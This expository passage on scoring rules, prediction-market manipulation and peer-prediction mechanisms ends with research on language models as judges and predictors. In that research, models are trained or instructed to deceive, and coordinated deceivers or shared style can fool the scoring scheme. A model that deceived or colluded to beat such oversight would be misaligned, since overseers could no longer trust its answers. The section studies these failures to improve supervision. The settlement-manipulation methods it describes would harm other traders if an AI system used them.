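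The hospital could instead ask for one forecast with extra care and one without, and score only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the care and the expected quadratic deduction is 0.16. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it and scores the accurate 90% forecast for no extra care, for which the expected deduction is only 0.09. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that a single forecaster will always have some incentive to mislead in this way if the hospital picks whichever option looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike.

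Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and pays each the difference between its own score and the other's. For each treatment, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. A more predictable outcome now raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. If one claims that extra care carries a 95% risk and the other reports the true 20%, the hospital provides the care and the first forecaster loses, on average, 0.75², or 0.56, to the second. Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the treatment it would choose if it knew them too.

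This removes the incentive to influence the hospital's choice, but not the incentive to interfere in other ways. In the discussion under *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a reader points out that if everyone expects Bob to become president, a forecaster could bribe him to drop out and then bet on Alice. Each of Hudson's forecasters earns the difference between two scores, as a trader does under a market scoring rule, so it has the same incentive to bring about outcomes to which the other forecaster gave a low probability.

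### Secrets made to be sold

An agent can create information to sell without changing anything the buyer cares about. Suppose it flips a coin, hides the result and offers to reveal it to a buyer who pays for information gain. It earns 1 bit for revealing the result and can then flip the coin again, like the exploring agent that kept throwing a die. The buyer pays for information it never needed, even though the report is true, the buyer can check it, and the agent gains nothing by splitting or reversing it.

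A buyer can refuse to pay for such secrets by fixing its questions in advance, or by paying only for what news is worth to its own decisions. News of a coin toss that affects no decision is then worth nothing. But the agent may be able to create a need for the news. Suppose the geologist tosses a coin to decide which of two warehouses will store the oil company's drilling equipment, and then sells the company the location. Without the news, the company would have an even chance of sending trucks to the wrong warehouse, which would cost $10,000, so the news is worth $5,000 on average.

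Frankel and Kamenica's measures still reward this, because they compare the company's beliefs just before and just after the message. If the company instead pays for the fall in the entropy of its beliefs since before the geologist had access to the equipment, it pays nothing, because it knew the location then and knows it again after the message. But an entropy payment has the faults described earlier, and it doesn't help with a new coin, whose result the company never knew.

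### Traders who vote on the result

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) studies a market whose traders jointly decide its outcome. Alice and Bob each privately form a yes-or-no opinion, have one chance to trade, and then vote. The market opens at 50% and settles on the share of yes votes, which can be 0, one half or 1. Alice always trades, but Bob might not, and if he doesn't, he votes for his real opinion. The model resembles an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings that students would give their instructors.

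Under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, suppose Alice lowers the price to 20%. She now profits from a low result, so Bob knows she will vote no. If he votes no too, he can move the price to zero, and if he votes yes, he can move it to 50%. Either choice earns him $22.31, as in the table above. At a price above 20% he would have preferred to vote with her, and at a price below 20%, against her. Alice therefore lowers the price to exactly 20%, and Bob votes no with her. She earns $47.00 and he earns $22.31, which add up to the most the sponsor can lose.

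Bob's opinion has no effect on his vote in this equilibrium. Alice guesses his opinion to choose between a low and a high result, in case he does not trade. She gives up this plan only if he is very likely to stay out of the market. The probability must exceed 83% in one example that Chakraborty and Das work out for the logarithmic rule, and 96% in another. Above that threshold, Alice sets the price to her honest estimate of the result, and others can usually work out her opinion from it. Whenever Bob trades, the final price matches the result exactly, so a sponsor who checked only the market's accuracy would not notice that the votes had become meaningless.

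### Paying people not to cause harm

A sponsor can remove the reward for sabotage by giving the agent a stake in the outcome the sponsor wants. Suppose an engineer forecasts the chance that a launch will be on time, is scored by the quadratic rule, and can delay the launch. If the chance is 80%, an honest forecast brings an average deduction of 0.16. He can avoid any deduction by delaying the launch and forecasting zero. If the company adds a bonus of 1 for an on-time launch, an honest engineer expects p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is the chance of an on-time launch. This rises with p, so he no longer gains by causing a delay. He still has a reason to be honest, because the bonus doesn't depend on his forecast.

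Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward an agent for harming the sponsor. They prove that with n agents, the sponsor may have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this protection. One reason may be that everyone who could delay the launch needs a separate bonus like the engineer's, whereas a market scoring rule spreads one limited subsidy over all the traders. Adding the bonus to the market's scoring rule would not help, because each trader earns the difference between two scores and the bonus cancels out.

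### Real markets

People bet on which words executives of the crypto exchange Coinbase would use on its October 2025 earnings call with investors. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong said that he had been following the market, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3". He later called his remark trolling. According to *Mantic Monday*, a 2026 blog column on prediction markets, about $50,000 was at stake and Armstrong is worth $10 billion. He could decide the outcome just by saying the words, and almost anyone else on the call would have found the sum worth having.

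An agent can sometimes profit just by controlling the source that a market uses to decide the outcome. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction-market exchanges, ran a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. *Mantic Monday* reports that a few hours before settlement, the institute's map changed to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket settled the contract as "yes", and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. The winnings were around half a million dollars, according to the column's guess from the size of the market.

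Other suspicious trades seem to have relied on inside knowledge. One trader made $1 million by correctly answering 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings. Another bet $32,000 that Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, would be captured, just before American forces captured him in January 2026. When the column appeared, the public did not know who either trader was. The column argues that such trades hurt other traders but make prices more accurate. That is true of a single trade, but employees can profit only from facts that their organisation hasn't published, so these markets also give them a reason to delay publication.

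The column warns against reading much into such stories, since Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and its main American rival, Kalshi, settles nearly five thousand. Some accusations are also implausible. When a White House briefing ended 36 seconds before the 65-minute mark that people had bet on, many suspected the press secretary, but one commentator calculated that she could have won only about $4,000.

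Researchers have much better evidence about a contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) shows how a trader can profit by buying the contract and then buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The rise was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was close to even as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in those close windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

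The researchers classed about 1,600 windows as manipulated, the 10% with the most unusual final order flow. Contracts priced at 90% or more just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but they lost 34% of the time in manipulated windows where the late trades ran against the favoured side. Overturning a nearly certain result is especially profitable, both here and for a trader who controls an event, because the other side of the contract costs ten cents or less and pays a dollar if it wins.

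Dai and colleagues identified 821 of the contract's roughly 243,000 wallets as manipulators. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers chose the wallets by their profits, so some may have been lucky. Polymarket's response provided a further test. The first version of the study appeared on 30 June, and Bloomberg reported it in July. In August, Polymarket stopped settling the contract on a single price and began using an average, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. With that average, a push in the final ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far as before.

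The unusual trading largely disappeared after the change. Under the same rule, 921 wallets had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change, but they made only about $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Wallets chosen for their past profits were likely to make less afterward, but luck would not explain why order flow on Binance also changed. A longer window also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also settled on a single price, yet order flow rose by only about 7% at its closes.

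American law requires that listed contracts be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, repeated in a 2026 staff advisory that the rule applies to contracts on events. That year, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved similar yes-or-no options on stock indexes, including the Nasdaq-100. Moving an index is presumably harder than moving Bitcoin's price for ten seconds, but traders holding these options have the same incentive to try.

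### Traders who want the price to be wrong

Some traders cannot affect the outcome but want others to believe a false forecast. A candidate might buy shares in their own victory to encourage donors, and the supplier in the opening example wants the launch to look on time. Such traders lose money on average when they move the price away from the true chance. Suppose the true chance of an on-time launch is 60% and the supplier moves the price from 60% to 80%. With b at $100, the supplier expects to lose $10.46, and a trader who knows the true chance expects to earn the same amount by moving the price back.

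Hanson argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a trader who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. The target these traders expect on average doesn't affect the price, presumably because they allow for it. Their uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because unpredictable manipulation makes it more profitable to know the truth, which encourages more traders to find it out. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson describes manipulators as essentially noise traders, people whose trades carry no information about the outcome.

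In the laboratory markets of *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what outside observers would forecast from the price, and these traders tried to manipulate the price. In an earlier experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, as summarised by Dai and colleagues, other traders expected the biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before.

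Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this outside the laboratory, on 817 markets run by the website Manifold. Its users traded in a currency that they could turn into charitable donations but not cash. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They made a single trade in each market in the first two groups, buying enough shares to raise the price by 5 points in one group and to lower it by 5 points in the other. They did not trade in the third group. They then recorded the price in every market each hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

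Their trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the raised and lowered groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The table shows how much of the gap closed in the first week in different kinds of market:

| Markets compared | Gap closed | Gap closed in the other markets |
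|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% |
| More total trading than the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all four differences fit the model Rasooly and Rozzi built beforehand. In that model, traders are cautious and have limited money, so they undo only part of a push to the price even if they don't believe the new price. They undo less if they take the new price as evidence about the event, and nothing if they adopt it as their own estimate. A forecast on another site gives them less reason to learn from the price.

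The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points. The gap shrank somewhat faster but was still there after six days, when Manifold announced that it was closing these markets. The trades cost an average of $15.72 each.

The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, because it hardly offered the reward their argument depends on. The main experiment excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, so a trader who corrected the price could earn very little. Manifold's traders also had no particular reason to expect manipulation, while traders in the model know a manipulator is present. The experiment does show that a price in a small, quiet market can stay wrong for weeks after a single cheap trade. Larger markets cost more to move, but Rasooly and Rozzi expect that an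 expensive push might last longer, because other traders would find it harder to undo and might assume that whoever made it knew something. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) likewise warns that traders with enough money may keep prices away from the evidence for meaningful periods.

The Bitcoin contract shows a further limit to Hanson's argument. In Dai and colleagues' model of it, the manipulator's trades make Bitcoin's price less informative, because other participants can't tell whether a late order reflects news or an attempt to move the settlement. The model includes a trader who already knows Bitcoin's value, so the extra noise doesn't prompt anyone to find out more. Even in a real market, few people could do useful research in the last ten seconds.

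## Peer prediction: payment settled by another agent's report

Some questions never produce an outcome that a market could pay on. No later event will establish whether a hotel was comfortable or a grant proposal was original, and some facts, such as how often people text while driving, stay private. Peer prediction uses another agent's report in place of the outcome. For example, a website that collects product reviews can forecast what a second reviewer will say and pay the first reviewer for moving that forecast closer to the second's actual review. The website is the predictor, and it forecasts someone's opinion of the product instead of the product's quality.

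### Forecasting the next reviewer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, illustrate the method with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A reviewer who tries it forms a high opinion with probability 85% if it is good and 45% if it is bad. Before anyone reports, the website gives Bob, the second reviewer, a 65% chance of saying "high". If Alice says "high", the product is more likely to be good, and the forecast rises to

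(0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45²) / 0.65 = 0.71

If she says "low", it falls to 0.54. The website then waits for Bob's report and pays Alice the change in the forecast's logarithmic score. In nats, the payments are:

| Alice's report | Bob says "high" | Bob says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.090 | −0.193 |
| "Low" | −0.193 | 0.283 |

Suppose Alice has a low opinion. She still gives Bob a 54% chance of saying "high", because high opinions are more common. If the website paid reviewers for agreeing, she would say "high" too. With the payments in the table, she expects to earn 0.028 nats by saying "low" and to lose 0.041 by saying "high". The logarithmic rule is proper, so she does best when the website's forecast of Bob's report matches her own forecast, and reporting honestly makes them match. She doesn't have to calculate anything if she trusts the website to do it and expects Bob to be honest.

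Honest reviewers earn 0.015 nats on average, the average information gain about the other's report. The website can multiply every payment by the same factor to make honest work worthwhile. A reviewer who hasn't tried the product does best by reporting "high", which loses 0.009 nats on average, so trying it raises the expected payment by 0.024 nats. If trying it takes $1 worth of effort, the website has to pay about $42 per nat, plus a fixed fee so that reviewers don't lose money by taking part.

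### Everyone says the same thing

If Bob always says "high", Alice earns 0.090 nats per product by always saying "high" too, about six times the honest average. If both always say "low", they earn 0.283 nats, more than 18 times the honest average. At $42 per nat, that is $11.87 per product, compared with 64 cents for honest reviewers. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so both arrangements are equilibria, and nobody has to try the product. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that dishonest equilibria in the original method often pay more than the honest one.

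The profit comes from a mistake in the website's forecast, which keeps giving Bob a 35% chance of saying "low" even though he always says it. If the website updated its forecast using past reports and predicted "low" with certainty before Alice reported, her report wouldn't change the forecast, so she would earn nothing.

Miller and colleagues suggest several defences. After the reports are in, the website can randomly choose whose report will settle each payment. It can hire an outside expert when a pattern looks suspicious. It can also charge each reviewer's payment to another reviewer whose report doesn't affect it. The payments then add up to zero, so the reviewers as a group can't profit by colluding. But honest reviewers also earn zero on average, and colluders still avoid the effort of reviewing honestly.

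The method also depends on the website starting with the right forecast. If Alice has heard that the manufacturer recently changed suppliers, her forecast of Bob's review may differ from the website's, and she may misreport her opinion to move the website's forecast closer to hers. Miller and colleagues propose asking reviewers what they expect before they try the product.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

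Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets the starting forecast from the respondents themselves. Each one answers the question and also forecasts what share of the others will give each answer. The payment for an answer is

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / average forecast of that share)

The average here is a geometric mean. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The table applies this to Miller and colleagues' product, with a very large number of honest reviewers:

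| Product | Answer | Average forecast | Actual share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "High" | 68% | 85% | 0.22 |
| Good | "Low" | 31% | 15% | −0.73 |
| Bad | "High" | 61% | 45% | −0.30 |
| Bad | "Low" | 37% | 55% | 0.38 |

A reviewer with a low opinion gives the product a 79% chance of being bad. She therefore expects a payment of 0.15 for saying "low" and −0.19 for saying "high", even though she gives any other reviewer a 54% chance of saying "high". A second payment depends on how accurately she forecasts the share of reviewers giving each answer, so she has a reason to report that forecast honestly too.

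When the two payments have equal weight, the total across all respondents is zero. If everyone says "high" and forecasts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and each person earns ln 1 = 0. Colluders therefore no longer earn more than honest reviewers, but they don't earn less. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes the assumption of an infinite number of respondents as the main limitation of Prelec's result. Later researchers designed versions for small groups.

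### Comparing answers across questions

If reviewers judge many similar products, the website can learn how they behave without asking for forecasts. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed such a method for yes-or-no questions. For each product, Alice's payment is

1 if she and Bob agree, otherwise 0, minus the rate at which her answers match his on different products

The subtracted rate measures how often two reviewers would agree by chance. Honest reviewers of Miller and colleagues' product agree 62.5% of the time. Their answers about two different products match 54.5% of the time, so each earns 0.08 per product on average. Reviewers who always say "high" match every time, whether the products are the same or different, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

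This also removes the temptation to follow the majority. If Alice dislikes a product but says "high" anyway, her chance of agreeing with Bob about it rises from 46% to 54%. But her chance of matching his answer about a different product rises from 35% to 65%, so the amount the website subtracts rises by more than she gains.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof requires each reviewer to be right at least half the time. Each reviewer's incentive to be honest also depends on the other being honest. If Bob reversed all his answers, Alice would earn more by reversing hers too.

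### Why independent noise cannot raise the payment

Kong and Schoenebeck's framework explains why these repairs work. They propose paying Alice the mutual information between her report and Bob's, which is the average information gain about his report from learning hers:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

For honest reviewers, this is still 0.015 nats. A constant answer earns nothing, because the probabilities in the formula now describe what the reviewers actually say.

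Let X be Alice's private opinion, X′ the report she makes from it and Y Bob's report. She may lie, leave something out or toss a coin to decide what to say. But if her opinion is all she knows about the product, and her coin has no connection with Bob, then someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from X′. In symbols, I(X′; Y | X) = 0. The information that X and X′ together give about Y is the same in whichever order someone learns them:

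I(X; Y) + I(X′; Y | X) = I(X′; Y) + I(X; Y | X′)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data processing inequality, and it means Alice can't raise her average payment by distorting her opinion. If she reverses one answer in ten at random, her average payment falls from 0.0152 nats to 0.0095. The proof doesn't depend on Bob being honest, so reporting truthfully is a best strategy for Alice whatever he does. Because mutual information is symmetric, her noise also lowers Bob's payment.

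Unlike a surprise reward, this payment doesn't reward noise, because Alice's coin tosses don't help the predictor forecast Bob's report.

Kong and Schoenebeck also show that an agent paid in this way will do the work if she expects enough others to do it honestly. Laziness no longer pays better than honesty, but lazy equilibria can still exist. If Bob answers at random, Alice earns nothing whatever she says, so she may as well answer at random too.

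Reviewers can also agree to swap the words "high" and "low", which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this problem is unavoidable for a large class of methods that don't know the reviewers' prior, because honest reviewers can never earn strictly more than reviewers who agree on a relabelling. The problem is probably minor in practice, since a website could detect the swap by including a product whose quality it already knows.

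In practice, the website has to estimate the probabilities in the formula, but Kong and Schoenebeck's result for a broad family of such payments assumes an infinite number of questions. With 100 questions, two reviewers who each toss a fair coin for every answer will appear to share about 0.005 nats of information on average, a third of what honest reviewers share.

### Reviewing the box instead of the product

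The proof above assumes that Alice knows nothing about the product except her opinion of it. Suppose half the products come in red boxes and half in blue, and colour is unrelated to quality. Reviewers could agree to report "high" for every red box and "low" for every blue one, without opening any of them.

| Strategy | Mutual information | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest opinions | 0.015 nats | 0.08 |
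| Independent random answers | 0 | 0 |
| Always "high" | 0 | 0 |
| Colour of the box | 0.693 nats | 0.5 |

Reporting the box colour earns reviewers about 45 times as much as reporting honestly under the mutual information rule, and six times as much under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If the other reviewers report the colour, an honest reviewer earns nothing. Bayesian truth serum doesn't solve the problem either. All the reviewers of a red product can say "high" and forecast that the others will too. They each earn zero without any effort, and honest reviewers also earn zero on average.

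The data processing inequality still holds, but it now applies to everything Alice knows, including the colour, so she can't do better than report all her information about what Bob will say. The website wanted her information about the product, which is the same only when quality is the main thing the reviewers have in common.

Miller and colleagues recognised a form of this problem. An economist on a grant panel may have her own view of a proposal and some idea of what the computer scientists will think of it. If a computer scientist's report settles her payment, she may be tempted to report what she expects the computer scientists to think instead of her own view. They compare her to a yes-man, an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They suggest asking separately about every aspect that would help predict another report, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service.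 This helps when reviewers have opinions on all of these and would otherwise have to combine them in one answer. It doesn't stop reviewers from basing every answer on the colour of the box.

### Experiments and spot checks

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, 2014) tested whether people find these equilibria in an online experiment. Participants repeatedly played a peer prediction game with one another in real time, and they learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Most players were consistently honest when their pay did not depend on peer prediction, so the payments made reports worse in a task where honesty took no extra effort.

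Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) went further and argued that peer prediction can be worse than not using it. They proved that agents can always coordinate on a feature that takes less effort to observe than quality, such as the colour of the box. A buyer who can get the truth for a few items, for instance by having a teaching assistant regrade some essays, may do better to base payment only on those checks.

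The numbers for the boxes illustrate why. Suppose a trusted reviewer, as accurate as Alice, tries some of the products, and the website uses this person's reports instead of Bob's for those products. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Alice then earns 0.08 per checked product by being honest and nothing by reporting the colour. On the unchecked products, if everyone else reports the colour, she earns 0.5 by doing the same and nothing by being honest. She therefore has a reason to leave the group only if

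0.08 × share checked > 0.5 × share unchecked

This requires the website to check more than 86% of the products, and most of those checks go towards outweighing the incentive to report the colour, which the peer-prediction payments created. If the website instead pays a flat fee for unchecked products, reporting the colour never earns her anything extra, and honesty pays better however few products it checks. The website still has to scale up the payment for checked products enough to make it worth her effort to try all of them.

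### Markets settled by a later trader

A market can also do without an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have traders revise a forecast one after another. After each report the market closes with some probability, and the final forecast determines the payments for all but a few of the traders. If q is the final forecast and r is the forecast a trader reported, her score is

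Σ q ln r

This is the logarithmic score with the final forecast's probabilities in place of the outcome.

Because Srinivasan and colleagues' market closes at a random time, no trader knows that she will be the last. This addresses a problem that Miller and colleagues had noticed. If each reviewer's payment depends on the next reviewer's report, the last reviewer has no reason to be honest. The second-to-last reviewer then can't rely on that report and loses the incentive to be honest too, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues' solution was to keep the last three reports secret until all were in, then score the eighth of ten reviewers against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth.

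Their central idea is to settle payments using a better-informed trader's forecast in place of the true outcome. If the last trader knows everything Alice knows and more, shares her prior and is honest, then Alice expects the final forecast to equal her own on average, just as a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. She would then have no reason to misreport, except that the last trader also reads her report, so a lie can change the forecast that settles her payment.

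The last trader needs enough independent evidence to correct the lie. The geologist's original test was right 80% of the time at a site with a 20% chance of oil. Alice has a positive result, so she should report 50%. If she reports 6% instead, the last trader believes her test was negative, but may have results from further tests.

| Further tests the last trader has seen | Alice's expected score if honest | If she reports a negative test |
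|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.36 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −0.59 |
| 3 | −0.69 | −0.78 |

Alice gains from the lie unless the last trader has seen at least three more tests. She is tempted to claim a negative test because it makes the answer seem nearly certain, and near-certain forecasts get higher scores. Hanson's market scoring rule weakens this temptation by subtracting the score of the forecast she replaced. With that subtraction, one further test is enough to make honesty her best choice if she can only claim a positive or a negative result.

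Extra information does not help when signals are complements, like the two bits in the example where the event happens only if Alice's and Bob's bits differ. Suppose Alice's bit is 1, Bob trades last, and the market subtracts the old score. If Alice honestly moves the price to 40%, she expects to earn 0.013 nats. If she moves it to 60%, Bob infers that her bit is 0, combines this with his own bit and becomes certain of the wrong answer. The market settles on that answer, so Alice expects to earn 0.029 nats. If the market settled on the real outcome, she would expect to lose 0.068 nats with the same lie.

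A self-resolving market also has uninformative equilibria. If every trader reports that the event is certain, the final forecast agrees with all of them and each gets the highest possible score, zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies Srinivasan and colleagues' design as sequential peer prediction, and calls a market that settles on its own final price a bubble without fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the market at its final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders expected the replication results to determine their payments.

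### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on language models, which increasingly answer questions that no available judge can mark reliably. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one model write answers and three others label each answer correct or incorrect. The payments to the judges use a formula that needs only four questions. The researchers divide the questions into two groups and count four things for each pair of judges: answers that both call correct (a), answers that only the first does (b), answers that only the second does (c), and answers that neither does (d). The payment is

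(ad − bc for the first group) × (ad − bc for the second group)

A judge who gives every answer the same label earns nothing, because ad and bc are both zero. Independent noise lowers the expected payment here too. If a judge reverses one label in ten at random, the payment falls by 36% on average, because the expected value of ad − bc falls by a fifth in each group. But if half the answers are long, two judges who agree to call every long answer correct and every short one incorrect earn about 39 times as much as two honest reviewers of Miller and colleagues' product would under this formula.

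The judges were models with about 7 billion parameters, two of them from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family. The researchers adjusted the judges' probabilities for each label over ten rounds to increase their payments, without retraining the models. The table gives the accuracy of the judges' majority vote, in per cent, and that of the strongest of four other methods on each dataset:

| Dataset | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
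|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial. On MMLU, the individual judges began at 42%, 46% and 63% and all ended at 68% or 69%, so the weaker judges improved the most. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, the judges still did worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

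Chen and colleagues' proof that honesty is best assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. They consider this natural because the models run separately. But one of the DeepSeek judges is built on a Qwen model, and models trained on similar text are likely to share some misconceptions. A shared misconception raises two judges' payments in the same way as a fact they both know.

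### Language models as predictors

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend the method to free-form answers by using a language model, which they call the expert, as the predictor. The expert calculates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after reading it. The second model's score is

log P(first model's answer | second model's answer) − log P(first model's answer)

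This is Miller and colleagues' payment with a piece of writing in place of "high" or "low". The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the models' reasoning.

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from existing tests and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the trained model's size. Training on the verdicts of a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

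Qiu and colleagues found that a weak expert often detects deception better than a strong one. They suggest that a strong expert can largely work out the answer itself, so reading another model's answer helps it little. A weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones mislead it more. In contrast, models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

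Weak experts do not have a consistent advantage. When Qiu and colleagues paired honest and deceptive copies of the same model, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. But a 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well with copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model higher on 44% of questions, below chance.

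Correctness gave more worrying results. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations with a right-or-wrong label are bound to be low, but this doesn't explain why some are negative. They also report a correlation of 0.50 between average scores and average accuracy across subjects. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

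Their main theorem is that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward, provided the models and experts share a prior. The theorem covers models that distort their own private answers, much as the data processing inequality does, but not models that coordinate on something else, such as a common writing style. Shared style could matter a great deal when an expert has to predict hundreds of words. Qiu and colleagues tested part of this concern by using models from different families, and by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts still did well in both tests.

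The theorem also assumes that the experts' forecasts are accurate however the models behave. In the experiments, the experts were ordinary language models that did not adapt to the models they scored, so they could overpay for a coordinated lie, like the website that kept expecting Bob to be honest.

Qiu and colleagues tried this with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same lowered its own score on average, even when deceivers were in the majority. However, with three deceivers, whether the honest copy outscored them depended on how the results were measured. The deceivers were also following an instruction rather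 than being trained to maximise their scores, so they had no incentive to find the highest-scoring lies.
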